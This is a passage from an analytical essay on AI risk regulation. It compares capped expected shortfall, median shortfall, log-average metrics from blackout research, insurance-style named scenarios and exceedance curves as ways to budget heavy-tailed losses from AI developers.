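The regulator can safely divide B among developers. The industry's capped loss is never more than the sum of the developers' capped losses, and ES is subadditive, so the industry stays within B if every developer stays within its share. The probability limit is harder to divide, because two developers could each cause $600 billion in losses and together exceed H. To guarantee that the industry meets this limit, the regulator has to divide both H and q, as with a VaR budget.

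The pair leaves out the size of any loss above H. In the discussion of ceilings, developer D has one incident every year with α = 0.9, and developer E has a one-in-ten chance of an incident with α = 0.6. With H at $1 trillion, E looks safer on both conditions. Its capped ES is lower, as before, and its chance of exceeding H is 0.16 per cent against D's 0.20 per cent. But E is about three times as likely as D to cause a loss above $100 trillion. A further probability limit at $100 trillion would reveal this, but it would add another number that nobody can check against records. Confirming even the limit of 1 in 2,000 at 95 per cent confidence would take about 6,000 years without a breach.

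### Median shortfall

Median shortfall is the median of the losses beyond VaR, where ES is their average. For losses that vary continuously, it is simply VaR at a higher level. Losses above the 99% VaR have a probability of 1 per cent. The median splits them in half, so the chance of exceeding it is 0.5 per cent, which makes it the 99.5% VaR. In general,

median shortfall at level p = VaR((1 + p)/2).

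For a Pareto loss, median shortfall equals 2^(1/α) × VaR(p), which is finite for every α. If a developer has one incident a year, with α = 0.74 and a minimum loss of $1 billion, its 99% VaR is $504 billion and its median shortfall is about $1.3 trillion.

Median shortfall has all the weaknesses of VaR, including the difficulty of dividing a total among developers. A developer with a 0.4% yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people, and no other losses, has a 99% median shortfall of zero but a 99% ES of 3.2 billion deaths. Median shortfall would mainly be useful for describing a typical bad year to people who find quantiles confusing.

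### Averaging the logarithm of large losses

Power companies have a similar problem with blackouts. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, analysed outages at five US utilities. Most outages were small, but at one utility the costs of the largest tenth followed a Pareto tail with an index of 0.75. Large events there ranged from $2.40 to $3,523 per customer served. They conclude that VaR still works for such data but that ES "cannot be applied".

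They propose averaging the logarithm of the cost of every event above a fixed threshold u. For a Pareto tail,

average of log₁₀(cost) = log₁₀(u) + 0.434/α,

which is finite for every α above zero. Since u is fixed, the average depends only on the tail index. It contains the same information as the Hill estimator, which also averages logarithms. At the utility with an index of 0.75 the average was 0.96, equivalent to a cost of about $9 per customer.

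The method needs much less data than an ordinary average. A second paper, *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026), applies it to the minutes that customers spend without power. It multiplies the average logarithm by the yearly number of large events, so the index also reflects frequency. Estimating this index with a standard error of 10 per cent takes 200 large events. Without the logarithm, one utility would need about 65,000, even assuming that no blackout could be worse than one that cut off every customer for a month. The utility has about 65 large events a year, so it would need a thousand years of data instead of three.

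AI incidents are much rarer than power cuts. In *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) count damaged lines instead of minutes. Their weather category has only 29 large events in six years, and its index has a relative error of 25 per cent. A regulator might accept that error, but no one yet has a list of 29 AI incidents with losses above $1 billion.

The logarithm is stable because it shrinks the largest losses. An increase from $1 billion to $10 billion raises the base-10 logarithm by one, and so does an increase from $10 billion to $100 billion, although the second adds ten times as much harm. Two incidents of $10 billion each have the same average logarithm as one of $1 billion and one of $100 billion, but the first pair causes $20 billion of harm and the second $101 billion. The logarithm gives each extra dollar less weight as a loss grows, whereas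 the Dutch line gives extra weight to deaths in large accidents.

The average logarithm may also stay the same when safety work makes losses smaller. Ahmad and Dobson calculate that making every large blackout 10 per cent smaller lowers it by 0.105 (in natural logarithms), which is correct if the same events stay in the average. But some events would fall below the threshold and drop out, and with a Pareto tail the remaining events would have the same average as before. Only the version that includes frequency would improve, by about 7.5 per cent at α = 0.74.

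Even that version can mislead a regulator about catastrophes. For a Pareto tail, it equals the yearly frequency of large incidents divided by α. With a threshold of $1 billion, developer D scores 1.11 and developer E scores 0.17. E therefore looks more than six times safer, but it is three times as likely to cause a loss above $100 trillion.

### Estimated losses from named scenarios

The remaining option doesn't need a probability distribution. A regulator describes a disaster, asks experts what it would cost, and sets a maximum for that cost. Srivastava's deployment procedure and the Basel rules for banks both fall back on scenarios when the data are poor.

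Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the US government organise such estimates for AI every year. They base this on the data call of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, through which the government shares extreme terrorism losses with private insurers. Each year, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office publishes a detailed hypothetical attack, and insurers estimate their losses and how much of them the government would cover. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 per cent respond.

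In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to 168 hours. The Treasury specifies the exact coordinates of the crash and the kinds of structure it damages. An earlier exercise considered an attack on nuclear power plants, with losses above $240 billion.

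Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI war games already produce scenarios but rarely systematic cost estimates, which insurers have the staff to make and are used to making. A compulsory exercise would also reach far more insurers than a voluntary one. The terrorism data call had more than 700 participants in 2017 by one estimate, while a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had 57 underwriting firms. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

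Asking every insurer about the same event also makes it possible to add up their answers and get a total for that event. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, warned the Treasury that a single flaw found by AI could hit thousands of organisations at once. An insurer that looks only at its own customers may treat such losses as separate.

That figure would still be too low for a budget meant to cover all the harm, because insurers estimate only what insurance would pay. The proposal also covers only measurement and sets no limit. If a regulator added one, it would reward developers for reducing the damage from a failure but not for making the failure less likely. Restoring a failed service in three days instead of seven would lower the estimated loss, but halving the chance of the failure wouldn't change it, because the scenario assumes that the failure happens.

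The biggest gap is whatever the scenario leaves out. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI catastrophes might be global and trigger others, and that terrorism scenarios are much narrower. But they argue that an AI-assisted cyberattack or bioweapon would cause kinds of damage that insurers already estimate, and that people in 2001 thought terrorism was uninsurable too. This is a good argument for trying the exercise, but a weaker one for trusting an estimate of an event that would bankrupt the insurers making it.

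Scenarios become more useful if someone also estimates how often they would happen. *Dark Speculation* multiplies frequency by cost to get an expected loss, but the same numbers can provide points on an exceedance curve. Suppose experts expect a $50 billion disaster once in 50 years, a $240 billion one once in 500 years and a $2 trillion one once in 5,000 years. The last two together imply a loss above $100 billion about once in 455 years. The regulator can compare that frequency with a limit without calculating an average loss. The frequency is a lower bound, because disasters that nobody described would add to it.

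### Comparing the limits

The table compares these limits with an uncapped ES budget for a developer whose losses have a tail index of 1 or less.

| Limit | Does it exist? | Does it reward mitigation? | Can sparse data support it? | Does it reflect the worst outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped ES | No | No, unless α rises above 1 | No | They determine the result |
| Exceedance curve | Yes, but an endless line may be impossible to meet | Yes, at each size | For smaller losses; the rest needs a model | Up to the last point |
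| Capped ES with a probability limit | Yes | Yes, for frequency and for severity below H | For part of the capped ES; the probability needs a model | Their probability, but not their size |
| Median shortfall | Yes | Yes, until it reaches zero | Better than ES, but 99.5% is hard to check | No |
| Average logarithm × frequency | Yes | Yes, but little for shrinking the largest losses | Best of these, with about 200 large incidents | Weakly |
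| Named scenarios | Yes | For severity only | Needs no records, but depends on judgement | Only those that someone describes |

The exceedance curve and the capped pair do best overall. They are closely related, because the pair's probability limit is one point on the curve for yearly losses. The curve is easier to divide among developers, but the capped pair accounts for the size of losses between the VaR and H, where a curve set at only a few points would leave gaps.

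Records cannot supply the most important numbers for either. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to judge them. Assessors trace how an AI system could cause harm, place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record their assumptions. An assessor who chooses the wrong likelihood band may misjudge a frequency tenfold, which is serious but affects a frequency limit only in proportion. A small error in α, however, can change ES from finite to infinite.

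Ordinary ES may still be worth calculating alongside these limits. Ahmad and Dobson reject it for tracking blackouts but call it a significant advance, because it measures the worst events directly and lets planners weigh them against routine failures. Losses in some parts of an AI budget may also have a finite mean or a ceiling fixed by contract. For those parts, a developer that makes its worst incidents smaller gets credit under ES but may get none under a single probability limit.

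ES can also serve as a warning when the mean may be infinite. The regulator can calculate it with several ceilings and see how much it changes. If it barely changes, as in the earlier example at α = 1.5, ES is usable provided the model of the tail is right. If it grows many times over, as it did at α = 0.74, the result depends mostly on the ceiling and she should rely on the other limits.

Using several measures gives developers more room to argue. Developer E could point to its capped ES and average logarithm, and developer D to its lower chance of a loss above $100 trillion. The regulator would need to decide beforehand whether a developer must meet every limit or whether some measures are only for information.
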